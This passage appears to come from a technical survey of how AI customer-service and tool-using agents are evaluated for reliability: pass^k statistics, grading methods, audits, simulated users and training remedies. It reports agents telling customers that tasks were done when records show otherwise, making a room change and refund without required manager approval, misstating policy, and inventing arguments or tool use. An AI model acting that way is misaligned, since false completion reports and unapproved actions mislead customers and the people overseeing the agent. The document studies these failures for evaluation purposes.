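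Claude Opus 5 had a pass@1 of 66.50% and a pass^20 of 47.53%. For Kimi-K3, the figures were 57.37% and 17.60%. Both drops are large, but Opus 5's is much smaller than it would be if its failures were spread evenly. If every task had a 66.5% chance of success and the attempts were independent, pass^20 would be

0.665²⁰ ≈ 0.0003

or about 0.03%. On those assumptions, Opus 5 would most likely pass none of the 507 tasks all 20 times, and it passed 241. It would also almost certainly pass every task at least once, and yet it never passed 106. Its failures are therefore concentrated in certain tasks. On the remaining 160, it succeeded about 60% of the time.

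The published figures need some care because nobody can observe θᵢ directly. Researchers estimate it from C, the number of passes in N attempts. The unbiased estimates for one task are

pass@k ≈ 1 − (N − C choose k) ÷ (N choose k)

pass^k ≈ (C choose k) ÷ (N choose k)

With 20 attempts and k = 20, the estimate of pass^k is 1 if the agent passed every time and 0 otherwise. Li and colleagues preferred (C ÷ N)ᵏ, which separates weak models better but tends to be too high. Under this formula, a task with 19 passes scores 0.95²⁰, or 0.36. Kimi-K3's 17.60% comes from this formula, but the model passed only 68 tasks, or 13.4%, on all 20 attempts. Opus 5's 47.53% is exactly 241 out of 507 tasks, so the gap between the two models is larger than the difference between their headline figures.

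Strict counts allow a fairer comparison:

| Model | pass@1 (%) | Tasks passed every time | Tasks passed sometimes | Tasks never passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5 | 241 | 160 | 106 |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4 | 128 | 334 | 45 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9 | 82 | 358 | 67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3 | 231 | 129 | 147 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4 | 68 | 408 | 31 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7 | 38 | 415 | 54 |

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have nearly the same pass@1, but their passes are spread very differently across tasks. A company could give Astra the tasks it always passes and send the rest to staff. Kimi-K3 passes almost every task some of the time, so its failures are much harder to plan for. Because Kimi-K3 passed 476 tasks at least once, at most 31 are impossible, so most of the tasks that Opus 5 never passed can be solved.

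The simulated customer's wording also varies between attempts, much as real customers' wording would. Pass^20 therefore measures both how well an agent handles different phrasings and how much its own behaviour varies.

Rankings also depend on the mix of tasks. GPT-5.4 passed 68% of hotel-booking attempts and Opus 5 passed 50%, although Opus 5 did better in the other four domains. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that an apparent difference between agents may be an interaction between particular agents and particular tasks.

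In November 2026, Microsoft's *The check that catches agent failures can also train them* added results for Claude Opus 5.5. Its pass@1 was 67.2%, slightly above Opus 5's, and both models passed 241 tasks on every attempt. The post also divided the cost of all the attempts by the number of tasks an agent always passed. GPT-5.6 Sol had the lowest cost per successful attempt, at $0.127, but it cost $9.76 per task it always passed. GPT-6 Astra cost $0.291 per successful attempt and $7.45 per task it always passed. These estimates use list prices and leave out any damage from failed attempts, which would make the erratic models look worse.

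The measures can move in opposite directions. After further training on other tasks, Qwen3.8-27B passed 107 tasks on every attempt, up from 38, but the number it passed at least once fell from 453 to 446.

### Wrong, missing and extra effects

ThinkingBox uses a state grader to decide whether an attempt passed. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, a traveller asks for a quiet room, away from lifts and ice machines. The agent looks up the booking and tells the traveller that it has added the request, but the special requests field is still empty. Anyone who read only the conversation would probably pass this run.

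The grader can detect three kinds of error, and one run may contain several. Of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, 78% left a wrong value in a field, 43% made a change that should not have happened, and 25% left out a required change. Most of these failures were hard to see from outside, since in 67% of them the agent made at least one write call, got no explicit error from its last tool call and ended with a message indicating that the task was complete.

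A check of the final state can catch a premature write if the correct outcome is no change. One traveller wanted to swap a $1,450 suite for a cheaper room, a change that required a manager's approval. In 15 of 20 attempts, Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval, refunded the difference and marked the ticket as solved. Those attempts failed because in the correct final database, the traveller still had the suite.

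The same check does not detect when an agent makes the right call too early, for example by luckily guessing the customer's preferred day. For 477 of the 507 tasks, it also does not cover what the agent told the customer. For the other 30, a language model also answers a narrow yes-or-no question, such as whether the agent explained that a quiet room is subject to availability.

### Three requests in one conversation

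Pass^k measures repeated attempts at the same task, each from a fresh start, but an agent may also have to succeed several times in one conversation. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tests this with 2,620 problems that draw on 1,827 tools. Each conversation opens with a vague request, such as a question about when "a big game" takes place. The simulated user reveals that it is a Lakers basketball game in October only if the agent asks. After the agent answers, the user makes two more requests that build on the conversation.

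Claude Opus 4.8 did best of nine models. It fully resolved 69.6% of requests, but resolved all three requests in only 39.8% of conversations. If the three outcomes were independent, the second figure would be about 34% (0.696³), so successes cluster somewhat within conversations.

All nine models did worse on both follow-ups than on the opening request, which is designed to lack details. Opus 4.8 resolved 74.7% of the opening requests, 65.4% of the first follow-ups and 68.6% of the second. GPT-4o-mini fell from 65.2% to 50.3% by the second follow-up. The drop is surprising if missing details are the main difficulty.

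The scoring may explain some of the drop. A language model scored each request separately and was given only the tool results from that part of the conversation. An agent that correctly reused a fact it had looked up earlier could therefore seem to have invented it. Gholami and colleagues acknowledge the problem but have not measured its effect. GPT-OSS-120B, which had the largest drop, also often answered in plain text without calling the tool that closes a request. Whole conversations were much harder than single requests, but the results do not prove that agents forget what came before.

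A second score from the same test shows how grading style can mislead. The judge rated each conversation for consistency, relevance, efficiency, correctness and adaptability. GPT-5.4-mini had the highest overall rating but the second-lowest success rate, 56.3%. It made few calls and wrote coherent answers, but these often did not give users what they had asked for.

### Twelve measures of reliability

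Success rates leave out much of what a company would want to know before relying on an agent. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton borrow ideas from aviation, nuclear power and other industries where failures are dangerous. They propose 12 metrics:

| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether repeated attempts at a task all pass or all fail |
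| | Mix of actions | Whether attempts use the same kinds of action equally often |
| | Order of actions | Whether attempts take their actions in the same sequence |
| | Resources | How much cost, time and other usage vary between attempts |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
| | Environment | How much accuracy survives changes to data formats and tool interfaces |
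| | Prompt | How much accuracy survives a rewording of the instructions |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether an agent that is 80% confident succeeds 80% of the time |
| | Discrimination | Whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails |
| | Brier score | The average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Compliance | The share of runs that break no rule |
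| | Harm | How serious the violations are when they occur |

Outcome consistency is the average over tasks of

(2pᵢ − 1)²

where pᵢ is the share of attempts at task i that pass. It is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails and 0 if it passes half the time. Unlike pass^k, it does not reward success, so the 106 ThinkingBox tasks that Opus 5 never passed would raise its score. This separates reliability from ability, but a company would need both figures. (The unreliability measure in the sharding experiments also describes spread, but between good and bad runs rather than between passes and failures.)

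Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on GAIA, a set of research tasks for a general assistant, and on 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. Over that period, accuracy rose much faster than overall reliability, which they define as the average of consistency, robustness and predictability. Reliability improved moderately on tau-bench and barely at all on GAIA. They left safety out of the average because averaging could mask a single catastrophic error.

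Newer models were generally better calibrated and broke fewer rules, but their outcomes were still inconsistent. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents handled tool faults well, but many did worse when the instructions were reworded.

Agents were also more consistent in the kinds of action they took than in the order they took them. Some of this gap is built into the metrics. Runs that differ in their mix of actions must differ at least as much in sequence, so the mix score can never be lower than the order score. Order can still matter a great deal. In one run, an agent might search for seats, cancel a booking and book a new flight, and in another it might cancel before searching. The two runs would score 1 for mix and about 0.33 for order. But swapping two harmless lookups would lower the order score just as much, so a low order score alone does not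 show that an agent acts too early.

The results come from two benchmarks, each run with one software harness and five attempts per task. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 airline tasks because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24 of the original 50. On the full set, agents looked less accurate and worse calibrated, because an agent that correctly solves a task with a faulty answer key appears overconfident.

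### Four ways to grade a run

A reliability figure also depends on how the grader decides that a run passed. Four methods are common:

| Method | What it examines | What it can wrongly pass | What it can wrongly fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final state | The records at the end | A lucky guess or a false statement to the user | A valid outcome that the designers did not foresee |
| Reference path | How closely the calls match a model solution | A false statement to the user | A valid solution by another route |
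| Procedure audit | Whether each action and statement followed the rules and the evidence | A violation that the auditor overlooks | Harmless differences in wording |
| Model judge | The conversation, often with tool results | A confident report of work the agent never did | A correct answer based on evidence the judge cannot see |

Matching an agent's tool calls to a reference path is the strictest scoring method and often the least fair. In Microsoft's example, a test requires an agent to fetch the booking, fetch the customer's profile, change the booking and update the ticket, in that order. An agent that reads the ticket first or skips the unneeded profile would fail despite doing the job. Gaia2 avoids some of these unfair failures by matching only write calls.

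Grading by final state accepts any sequence of calls that reaches the correct state, so it can pass an unjustified call, as the Gold Action Recall results on BFCL showed. A language-model judge can consider meaning, but a confident ending easily misleads it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examines τ²-bench runs in which the agent claims success although the database shows failure. Language-model judges systematically missed these cases, and a simple trained classifier did better.

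Combining methods is therefore safer than relying on any single one. ThinkingBox uses database checks for records and a judge only for questions that a database cannot answer. Neither method shows whether the agent was entitled to act when it did, which requires an audit of the procedure.

### Passing runs with faulty procedure

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, audited runs from the retail and airline domains of tau-bench. They had GPT-5 read each conversation with the written policy and the expected solution. A passing run kept its pass only if it met six conditions:

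- The agent's actions followed the policy.
- Its statements about the policy were accurate.
- It had done what it said it had done.
- It reported data from the tools correctly.
- It respected the customer's stated wishes.
- It answered the customer's questions or explained why it could not.

Between 27% and 78% of the passing runs broke at least one condition, depending on the model and domain. The table shows scores before and after removing those runs, in per cent:

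| Model and domain | Success | Success without violations | pass^4 | pass^4 without violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, retail | 79 | 58 | 58 | 24 |
| GPT-5, airline | 60 | 44 | 44 | 18 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, retail | 61 | 27 | 31 | 4 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking, airline | 48 | 30 | 28 | 6 |
| Mistral-Large-3, retail | 68 | 16 | 46 | 3 |
| Mistral-Large-3, airline | 40 | 9 | 18 | 2 |

The audit changes the ranking as well as the scores. Mistral passed more retail runs than Kimi, but Kimi had more passes without a violation.

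In the airline domain, actions that broke the policy made up 35% of GPT-5's violations, 30% of Kimi's and 24% of Mistral's, so the figures above do not mean that up to 78% of successes involved a premature call. Kimi's most common fault was misstating the policy, and Mistral's was misreporting data, such as a refund amount. These faults can harm customers, but better timing of tool calls would not fix them. The audit also treats every violation as equally serious.

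Cao and colleagues checked all 131 flagged airline runs by hand and confirmed about 94% to 95% of them for each model. Some of the false alarms were trivial, such as flagging an agent for saying "forfeited" where the policy used "non-refundable". The judge seldom raised a false alarm, but this check does not show how many violations it missed. GPT-5 also judged its own runs, so it may have overlooked mistakes it tends to make.

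### Errors from the simulated user

The simulated user can cause a run that the agent handled correctly to fail, or one that it mishandled to pass. In some of the tau-bench runs, the user confirmed an action and ended the conversation in the same message, before the agent could make the write call. These runs passed because the correct outcome was an unchanged database. Cao and colleagues also found tasks in which one part of the grader accepted an alternative solution and another part rejected it.

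Li and colleagues audited the simulated customer in ThinkingBox on a larger scale. They had two language models read 19,390 of its replies and flag important claims that neither the customer's instructions nor the conversation supported. The models flagged 6.3% of the replies, and nearly 10% of the conversations in which the customer replied contained at least one flagged reply. Two people then reviewed a sample of 60 flagged and 60 unflagged replies. They agreed with the models on all the unflagged replies, but each confirmed only about half of the flagged ones. The true rate of replies with unsupported claims may therefore be closer to 3%.

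Even a low error rate can distort comparisons if it varies between agents. The models flagged 0.4% of the replies in conversations with Qwen3.6-27B and 23.9% in conversations with GPT-5.2. An agent's questions influence what the simulated customer says, so agents may be treated differently even when the same simulator is used for all of them. But people did not check the rates for individual agents, and some of the difference may come from false alarms.

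Other simulators have more visible faults. During the development of ToolTurns, an automatic checker flagged 43% of 1,272 sampled simulated messages for problems such as repeating earlier text or ignoring the context. A second program then rewrote nearly all the flagged messages. People preferred the new version in 63% of 120 comparisons, which suggests the rewriting helped but often made little difference.

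Simulated customers are also easier to deal with than real ones. ThinkingBox's customer always cooperates, never changes their goal and is not designed to misremember facts. An agent's pass^20 could therefore be lower with real customers even if the simulator made no mistakes.

### Finding the first wrong decision

A failed run may contain dozens of messages and several mistakes, and the most visible mistake may not have caused the others. Many researchers sort failures into categories, but most of these categories describe what went wrong without showing where the failure began.

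ThinkingBox assigns each failed run one label using a fixed priority order. If the agent met a tool error, a failed precondition or an empty lookup and did not recover, the label is "tool usage", even if the agent also changed the wrong record. This label covers 80% of failures on average. In one case, an employee with read-only access to an admin panel asked for write access. The policy required the agent to treat a change in access level as a new access request. The agent called the tool that grants access and got an error because the employee already had access. The error is the visible failure, but the agent's first wrong decision was probably to make that call. Li and colleagues describe their labels as observations, not causes.

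*TRACER* (2026), a July 2026 paper on spotting failures early in task-oriented dialogue, uses four categories:

- **Information incompleteness:** the conversation never settles all the details of the task.
- **Contradiction:** the system and the user disagree about facts or conditions.
- **State instability:** the system's record of the request keeps changing.
- **Task drift:** the conversation moves away from the task or mixes unrelated ones.

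People agreed with the automatic label in 56 of 60 failed dialogues. The sample was designed to include 15 dialogues from each category, so it does not show how common each category is. The first category comes closest to a premature call, but it describes the whole conversation. The details may be missing because the agent never asked, because the user did not answer, or because the agent did not retain the answer. TRACER's label alone does not identify the turn on which the agent should have acted differently.

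Other schemes do identify the step where a run failed. *Aegis* (2025) labels the first unsuccessful subtask in each of 142 failed runs and ignores errors that the agent corrected. *AgentRx* (2026) gives one label to the critical step, which *AgentAtlas* (2026) describes as the first step from which the run could not recover. Allowing only one label avoids the double counting that *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) found in another scheme, where a single skipped search counted as both straying from the goal and disobeying an instruction.

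The first unrecoverable step can still come later than the first wrong decision. The agent that added Apple to a watchlist without asking which company the user meant could have removed the entry if it had a suitable tool. By the AgentRx definition, the critical step might then be the later turn on which it failed to remove the entry. The label can also leave out the cause, since an annotator might reasonably record the Apple call as a correct tool with a wrong argument, although the agent's mistake was calling any tool before asking.

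Repeated runs could help find the step where a failed run went wrong. A researcher could restore the conversation and environment after each step, let the agent continue 20 times from there, and look for the first step after which the success rate drops sharply. Opus 5 makes about ten tool calls per attempt in ThinkingBox, so checking one failed run would require about 200 continuations. The estimates would still be rough, because with 20 continuations per step, the standard error is about 11 percentage points when the true success rate is 50%.

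Even this method would miss a lucky guess. If the agent books Sunday without asking and the customer wanted Sunday, the success rate rises after the premature call. To detect the guess, a researcher has to check where each argument came from. If neither the customer nor a tool result pointed to Sunday before the call, the agent guessed, even though the booking is correct.

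## State records and training methods that reduce the failures

Remedies offer some evidence of why an agent first went wrong, not just where, because each one acts on a suspected cause. A written record of the request should help if agents lose track of it, better tool suggestions should help if they pick poor tools, and a different reward should help if training taught them to call tools too readily. A remedy can also work for a reason its designers did not intend, so the most useful experiments test its parts separately.

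### A written record in four stages

Correct recaps recovered part of GPT 5.5's loss when users changed their requests, but the experimenters had to write them. Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *From State to Action*, trained agents to keep such a record themselves. Their method, OODA-Tool, dates from August 2026 and takes its name from a military decision cycle described by John Boyd. The agent goes through four stages before each tool call or message:

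- **Observe** records the goal, the values and constraints in force, recent tool results and the source of each value. If the user changes a value, the old one stays in the record, marked as superseded.
- **Orient** decides whether to call a tool, ask, answer directly, recover from a failure or stop. It also lists any missing values.
- **Decide** picks the tools and their order, but leaves the arguments blank.
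- **Act** fills in the arguments, or writes the question or answer.

When the airline's customer says only that they can't make Friday's flight, Observe should record no new date, and Orient should choose to ask. The controller, which is ordinary software, then rejects any plan from Decide that includes a tool call. The Retry experiment on BFCL also blocked suspect calls, but its fixed rules often interrupted the wrong turn. Orient learns from labelled examples instead.

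Guo and colleagues trained Qwen3 models on ToolDial, a collection of 11,111 conversations involving tools. They compared OODA-Tool with an agent trained to write its calls directly, and with α-UMi, an older method that divides the work between a planner, a caller and a summariser. A tool call counts as a success only if the tool and all its arguments are right. The figures are success rates in per cent:

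| Model size | Direct calling | α-UMi | OODA-Tool, one model call | OODA-Tool, four model calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 78.2 | 82.9 | 83.9 | 85.1 |
| 1.7B | 78.7 | 83.9 | 84.2 | 85.5 |
| 4B | 80.3 | 85.8 | 86.1 | 87.3 |
| 8B | 83.6 | 88.1 | 88.5 | 89.5 |
| 14B | 90.4 | 93.9 | 94.1 | 94.9 |

The full method beat direct calling by 6.86 points at 0.6B and by 4.48 at 14B. It beat α-UMi, an older method that also divides up the decision, by only 2.2 and 1.0 points, so much of the gain may come from that division. A model that wrote all four stages in a single output achieved about four fifths of the gain at every size. Extra computation alone does not explain the improvement, since combining four direct answers at 1.7B raised success by only 0.2 points.

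The gains were largest on turns where the agent had the most to keep track of. At 1.7B parameters, OODA-Tool gained 15.9 points on turns with missing information and 16.3 on turns with a long history, but only 3.2 on turns that needed several parallel calls. Each of these figures comes from only 60 to 80 turns. On 500 turns chosen because they were prone to rare errors, premature calls fell from 9.0% to 3.0%, and outdated or unsupported arguments from 7.5% to 1.5%.

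### What each stage contributes

To find out which parts mattered, Guo and colleagues removed or changed them one at a time:

| Version | Success, all turns (%) | Success, information missing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 85.0 | 83.0 |
| One set of trained weights for all stages | 83.5 | 80.0 |
| Free text instead of fixed fields | 82.7 | 74.0 |
| Conversation hidden after Observe | 81.5 | 78.0 |
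| Decide and Act merged | 79.5 | 73.0 |
| No Orient | 77.6 | 66.0 |

Removing Orient hurt performance most, especially when information was missing. This fits the idea that agents fail because nothing makes them consider whether to act. However, the agent's score for choosing between a tool call and another kind of reply fell only from 98.0 to 97.1, while its score for recording values correctly fell from 82.0 to 69.4. Orient therefore seems to do more than hold back calls, and the experiment does not separate its effects.

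Guo and colleagues' result for Decide and Act concerns agents that understand a request but fail to carry it out. They looked only at turns where the agent had recorded the relevant facts and chosen the right kind of move. The agent's final output still contradicted the record on 3.9% of these turns when the two stages were separate, and on 10.7% when they were merged. A separate step for choosing the action thus makes agents more likely to do what they have worked out.

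The record also helps the agent choose the right arguments for tool calls. In one conversation, the user chose a museum from a list that gave three identifiers for each place. The direct agent found the right museum and the right tool, but copied the wrong identifier. OODA-Tool traced the user's choice back to the list and took the identifier that the next tool required.

### Probabilities in place of a transcript

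OODA-Tool can store a confidence next to each value, but it does not calculate how new evidence should shift belief between rival possibilities. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) does this in separate software, which uses the POMDP formula to update a probability for each hidden situation. The language model receives only those probabilities, not the transcript, when it chooses an action. It therefore can't build on its own earlier guesses, and two conversations that carry the same evidence in different words give it the same input.

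One of their two tests is the Tiger problem, a standard exercise in planning. A tiger is behind one of two doors, and the agent may open a door or listen. In the usual version, listening costs 1 and points to the correct door 85% of the time. Opening the safe door earns 10, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. After one growl from the left, the agent should believe with probability 0.85 that the tiger is there. Opening the right-hand door is then worth

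0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5

so the agent should listen again. A second growl from the left raises the probability to 0.97, and opening the right-hand door is now worth about 6.7. An agent that opens a door after the first growl has made the equivalent of a premature call.

Chattopadhayay and Halder report that the engine improved returns, calibration and consistency on this problem and on a simulated attack on a computer network. They also prove that the combined system is a sound POMDP policy as long as the model never sees the raw history. The proof shows that the probabilities contain everything an ideal agent would need, but a language model could still choose badly from them.

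The engine is hard to use for customer service mainly because somebody must first supply a model of the environment. An airline would have to list the hidden situations and estimate, for example, how often customers who want to cancel mention that they must arrive by Monday. This may be feasible for a few fare rules but much harder for everything a customer might want. If the list leaves out the right possibility, hiding the transcript also hides the evidence for it. A milder form of this problem may explain why OODA-Tool lost 3.5 points when its later stages could see only the record.

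### Suggestions for the next tool

OODA-Tool and the Belief-State Engine help an agent keep track of its situation, while tool-graph memory helps it choose its next tool. Tool-graph memory records which tools followed one another in successful past runs and bases its suggestions on these links. For instance, it might suggest `change_booking` after `get_booking`.

*Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (Hwang, Xuan and Kim, October 2026) tested two tool graph memory systems on nine open models. ToolNet shows the agent only the tools that have previously followed the one it last used. H-EPM leaves every tool available and suggests two. The paper used BFCL's multi-turn tasks and ToolSandbox, a conversational benchmark in which some tools work only after others have run. H-EPM beat an agent without memory by a statistically significant margin in four of the 18 comparisons,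 and ToolNet did so in none. On BFCL, ToolNet lowered the score of all nine models.

The researchers then changed parts of H-EPM on three models. The figures are ToolSandbox scores, from 0 to 1:

| Version | Mistral-Small-3.2-24B | gpt-oss-20b | Gemma-4-E4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 0.545 | 0.579 | 0.588 |
| H-EPM | 0.603 | 0.620 | 0.554 |
| H-EPM, random suggestions | 0.571 | 0.663 | 0.553 |
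| H-EPM, no suggestions | 0.602 | 0.633 | 0.598 |
| No memory, told to keep trying tools | 0.594 | 0.645 | 0.621 |
| H-EPM, correct suggestions | 0.682 | 0.643 | 0.666 |

For Mistral and gpt-oss, H-EPM did about as well or better without its suggestions, so the remembered links can't be the main source of its gains. The agents benefited mostly from making more tool calls, and a one-sentence instruction not to give up had a similar effect.

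The last row suggests that agents don't fail mainly by choosing the wrong tool. Always suggesting the correct next tool closed between 15% and 30% of the gap between the memory-free score and a perfect 1. This overstates the benefit of choosing the right tool, because the suggestion also tells the agent that it should call one. Wrong tool choices made up only 4% of the remaining failures, which is unsurprising when the agent has been told the right tool. In the other failures, agents gave up without making a necessary call, called a tool before its prerequisites were met, or used wrong arguments.

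Giving up was the most common of these failures. An instruction to keep trying suits ToolSandbox, but it is a poor general remedy because it could cause the opposite failure, a premature call. For example, an airline's agent could try a write call when it should ask the customer.

Hwang and colleagues had more success when they turned the same past runs into written advice for particular kinds of situations. One piece of advice led an agent to look up the date of a holiday before using it, a step that the tool graph never suggested. Overall, the advice significantly improved scores in nine of the 18 comparisons and worsened them in one. Adding H-EPM's suggestions to the advice lowered the scores of seven of the nine models.

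### Training on states that differ in one detail

Agents may also fail because their training never taught them to respond to small differences in what they know. Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues first measured this in Qwen3-8B in *StateAlign* (November 2026). When a required value was missing, the model noted the gap in 95% of its responses but asked the user for the value in only 65%. In one case, it ended its reasoning by deciding to ask for the user's phone number, but then called the tool with a made-up one.

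To build their training examples, the researchers took recorded conversations in which a call was correct and changed one condition:

| Change to the conversation | What the agent should do |
|---|---|
| None | Make the call |
| Remove a value the user gave | Ask the user |
| Remove a value that a tool can find | Look it up |
| Remove the tool and any substitutes | Decline |
| Add a result that completes the request | Stop and reply |

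In one pair of nearly identical requests, the user asks when an image was created. Only the first request includes the image's ID, so only the first justifies a call. The finished set had about 30,000 examples, and 55% of them had a partner that required a different action.

Lu and colleagues trained the models with GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning that samples several responses to the same prompt and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. When the task requires a call, a successful run earns

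R = 0.8ᵏ⁻¹ × α × c

Here k is the step at which the agent makes the main call, and α is 0.5 if it made unnecessary calls and 1 otherwise. The factor c is 1 if the agent also handles the next step correctly, or if the example has no next step. An agent that asks for a missing value and then makes the call earns 0.8, while one that calls before it has the value earns nothing.

This reward can't distinguish between two successful runs if one of them reasoned badly along the way. StateAlign therefore adds a score for each token, the small unit of text that a model writes:

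r = log P(token | this state) − log P(token | paired state)

A frozen copy of the original model calculates both probabilities, using an outline of the right behaviour for each state. The software limits r to between −1 and 1. If the image ID is missing, a sentence that assumes the agent has it fits the paired state better, so it gets a negative score. Training makes tokens with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely.

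The next table separates the effect of the reward from that of the token scores. The last two columns show how often the agent hallucinates tool use when it has no tool or only an irrelevant one. All scores are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model and training | BFCL multi-turn | ToolSandbox | Hallucination, no tool | Hallucination, irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, original | 39.8 | 67.4 | 49.9 | 28.4 |
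| Reward only | 46.9 | 73.6 | 54.7 | 31.8 |
| StateAlign | 48.3 | 73.3 | 44.1 | 24.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, original | 45.5 | 73.4 | 59.8 | 28.2 |
| Reward only | 53.0 | 76.2 | 62.2 | 30.3 |
| StateAlign | 55.2 | 79.3 | 56.1 | 25.0 |
| Qwen3-14B, original | 47.6 | 74.6 | 53.9 | 20.7 |
| Reward only | 54.3 | 81.0 | 56.9 | 25.2 |
| StateAlign | 54.8 | 81.3 | 45.0 | 22.6 |

Most of the BFCL gain came from the new examples and the reward, but training on these alone made every model hallucinate more. A model can therefore complete more tasks while becoming less likely to report that it lacks a suitable tool. The token scores reversed the increase in hallucination in every case except the 14B model with an irrelevant tool. StateAlign reduces the problem, but the 8B model still hallucinated in more than half of the cases with no tool.

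Lu and colleagues tested separately whether training made the agents ask more often, because BFCL scores alone would not show this. When Qwen3-8B recognised that a value was missing, it asked for it in 68.8% of responses before training and 83.2% after. Calls made after the model had reasoned that it should first ask or do something else fell from 17.4% to 4.5%. The trained model still picked the right tool in 97.1% of cases where the value was present, so it had not learned to ask every time.

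The same test also compares models before and after training, which the BFCL study of asking and refusing did not do. Two other training methods, ToolRL and LoopTool, use data in which about 87% of the examples require an immediate tool call. Their 8B models asked for the missing value in 70.4% and 80.6% of these responses, both above the original model's 68.8%. Training mostly on direct calls therefore does not always make a model less likely to ask, and the specialised models that rarely asked on BFCL may have had some other problem as well.

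### Recovery after an error message

Training on changing states also helped agents finish longer tasks. On BFCL turns that need several calls, the 8B StateAlign model made some calls but fewer than the task required, and then failed, in 6.8% of cases. The rate was 9.9% for a model trained on the same examples with standard GRPO, which rewarded single steps as either right or wrong.

Error messages reveal gaps in an agent's knowledge of its environment. In one BFCL task, a call to start a car failed because the doors were unlocked. The original Qwen3-8B reported this and asked whether to lock them. The StateAlign model locked the doors and tried again. It then learned that it also had to press the brake pedal, so it did and started the car.

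In 2.7% of all BFCL turns with an error, the StateAlign model replied without making another call and ultimately failed, compared with 11.6% for the original model and 5.7% for standard GRPO. On ToolSandbox scenarios with errors, its score rose from 68.9 to 73.5. The token scores raised success on BFCL turns with errors by 1.9 points for the 4B Qwen3 model, 2.1 for the 8B model and only 0.1 for the 14B model.

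The tool reports these errors, whereas the mistaken writes in SecondChance were seldom reported. The StateAlign tests therefore cover problems like learning to lock a car's doors after an error, but not noticing that the wrong customer now has roaming.

### Rewarding well-placed confidence

Zhou and colleagues, who gave the watchlist example, developed TRUST to address a side effect of reinforcement learning. A model is usually less certain when it is about to make a mistake, but training can reduce that difference. They measured certainty by perplexity, which is low when a model assigns high probability to its own output. In Qwen3-4B-Thinking, the perplexities of right and wrong decisions overlapped by 34.5% before further training, 70.2% after plain GRPO training on when to call a tool, and 35.3% after training with TRUST.

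It does so by changing the reward. Let m be the average perplexity of wrong decisions minus that of correct ones. TRUST turns this into a factor between 0 and 1:

c = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m/0.1))

If the model is equally certain of right and wrong decisions, c is 0.5. If wrong decisions have a perplexity 0.1 higher than right ones, c rises to 0.73, and if 0.1 lower, it falls to 0.27. The software multiplies c by 3 for the right kind of move, by 2 for a related one (asking instead of declining, for example) and by 1 for anything else. It adds separate rewards for correct answers and formatting. The total reward is therefore highest when the agent is right and is more certain of right decisions than of wrong ones.

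The scores in the next table are percentages. When2Call tests whether a model chooses correctly between answering, calling a tool, asking a question and declining, and the examples came from its training set.

| Version of Qwen3-4B-Thinking | When2Call | BFCL multi-turn | BFCL, parameter missing | ToolSandbox | ToolSandbox, information insufficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.4 | 52.0 | 35.0 | 52.9 | 90.8 |
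| Plain GRPO | 72.5 | 22.8 | 25.0 | 39.4 | 96.0 |
| TRUST | 80.8 | 49.6 | 45.5 | 56.4 | 94.4 |

More caution is not enough. The model trained with plain GRPO did best when ToolSandbox withheld necessary information but worst on the benchmark as a whole, because it also failed to act when it should have. On When2Call it made few unsupported tool calls, but it answered directly in 24.8% of the cases where it should have done something else. TRUST reduced that rate to 5.1%.

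TRUST raised the score on BFCL tasks with a missing parameter by 10.5 points, but the score on tasks with very long contexts fell from 51.0% to 34.5%, which left the multi-turn total slightly below the original model's. A second version of TRUST trains on whole conversations, with labels on at most two important turns in each. Starting from Qwen3-8B-Base, it scored 29.9% on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, compared with 22.5% for a similar method without the TRUST reward.

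### What a question adds

StateAlign and TRUST teach an agent what kind of move to make, but not which question to ask. Suppose an agent must choose between two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking when the customer must arrive may settle the choice, but asking which airline they prefer won't help, even though it reveals something about the customer.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLEAT*, value a question by how much it improves the result:

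value = average score after asking − average score after proceeding

To measure this, their software restores the same conversation with the same simulated user and continues it several times. In some continuations the agent first gets the answer to a chosen question. In the others it proceeds on its own and may still ask something later. If asking always leads to success and proceeding does so half the time, the question is worth 0.5. The earlier rule for deciding whether to ask used assumed probabilities, and CLEAT replaces them with measured outcomes.

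A small program, the controller, learns to predict these values. When the agent is deployed, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it only if that value is positive. The value depends on the agent as well as the question, since an agent that ignores the answer gains nothing from it. Huang and colleagues therefore update the controller as the agent learns. Freezing it early lowered the results in all six settings they checked, by 1.3 to 6.7 points.

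The method had the highest average score in all ten settings of the main comparison, which used Qwen3-4B. In τ²-Bench, it raised success from the untrained model's 23.8% to 35.0% in the airline domain and from 20.0% to 24.9% in telecom. Plain GRPO reached 24.3% in airline and 24.2% in telecom, so the new method's advantage in telecom was only 0.7 points. When training favoured the questions that revealed the most about the user, regardless of their effect on the task, scores were 3.3 points lower in airline and 2.0 points lower in telecom than with unguided training. Questions and tool calls share a limited number of turns in these domains, so an informative but unhelpful question may leave fewer turns for the task.

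The IN3 benchmark's judgment accuracy measures how often an agent correctly asks about vague requests and proceeds with complete ones. If 80 of 100 requests were vague, an agent that always asks would get a perfect score on the vague requests but be right on only 80% of all requests. CLEAT scored 83.95%, compared with 65.74% for the untrained model and 77.47% for supervised training, the best alternative.

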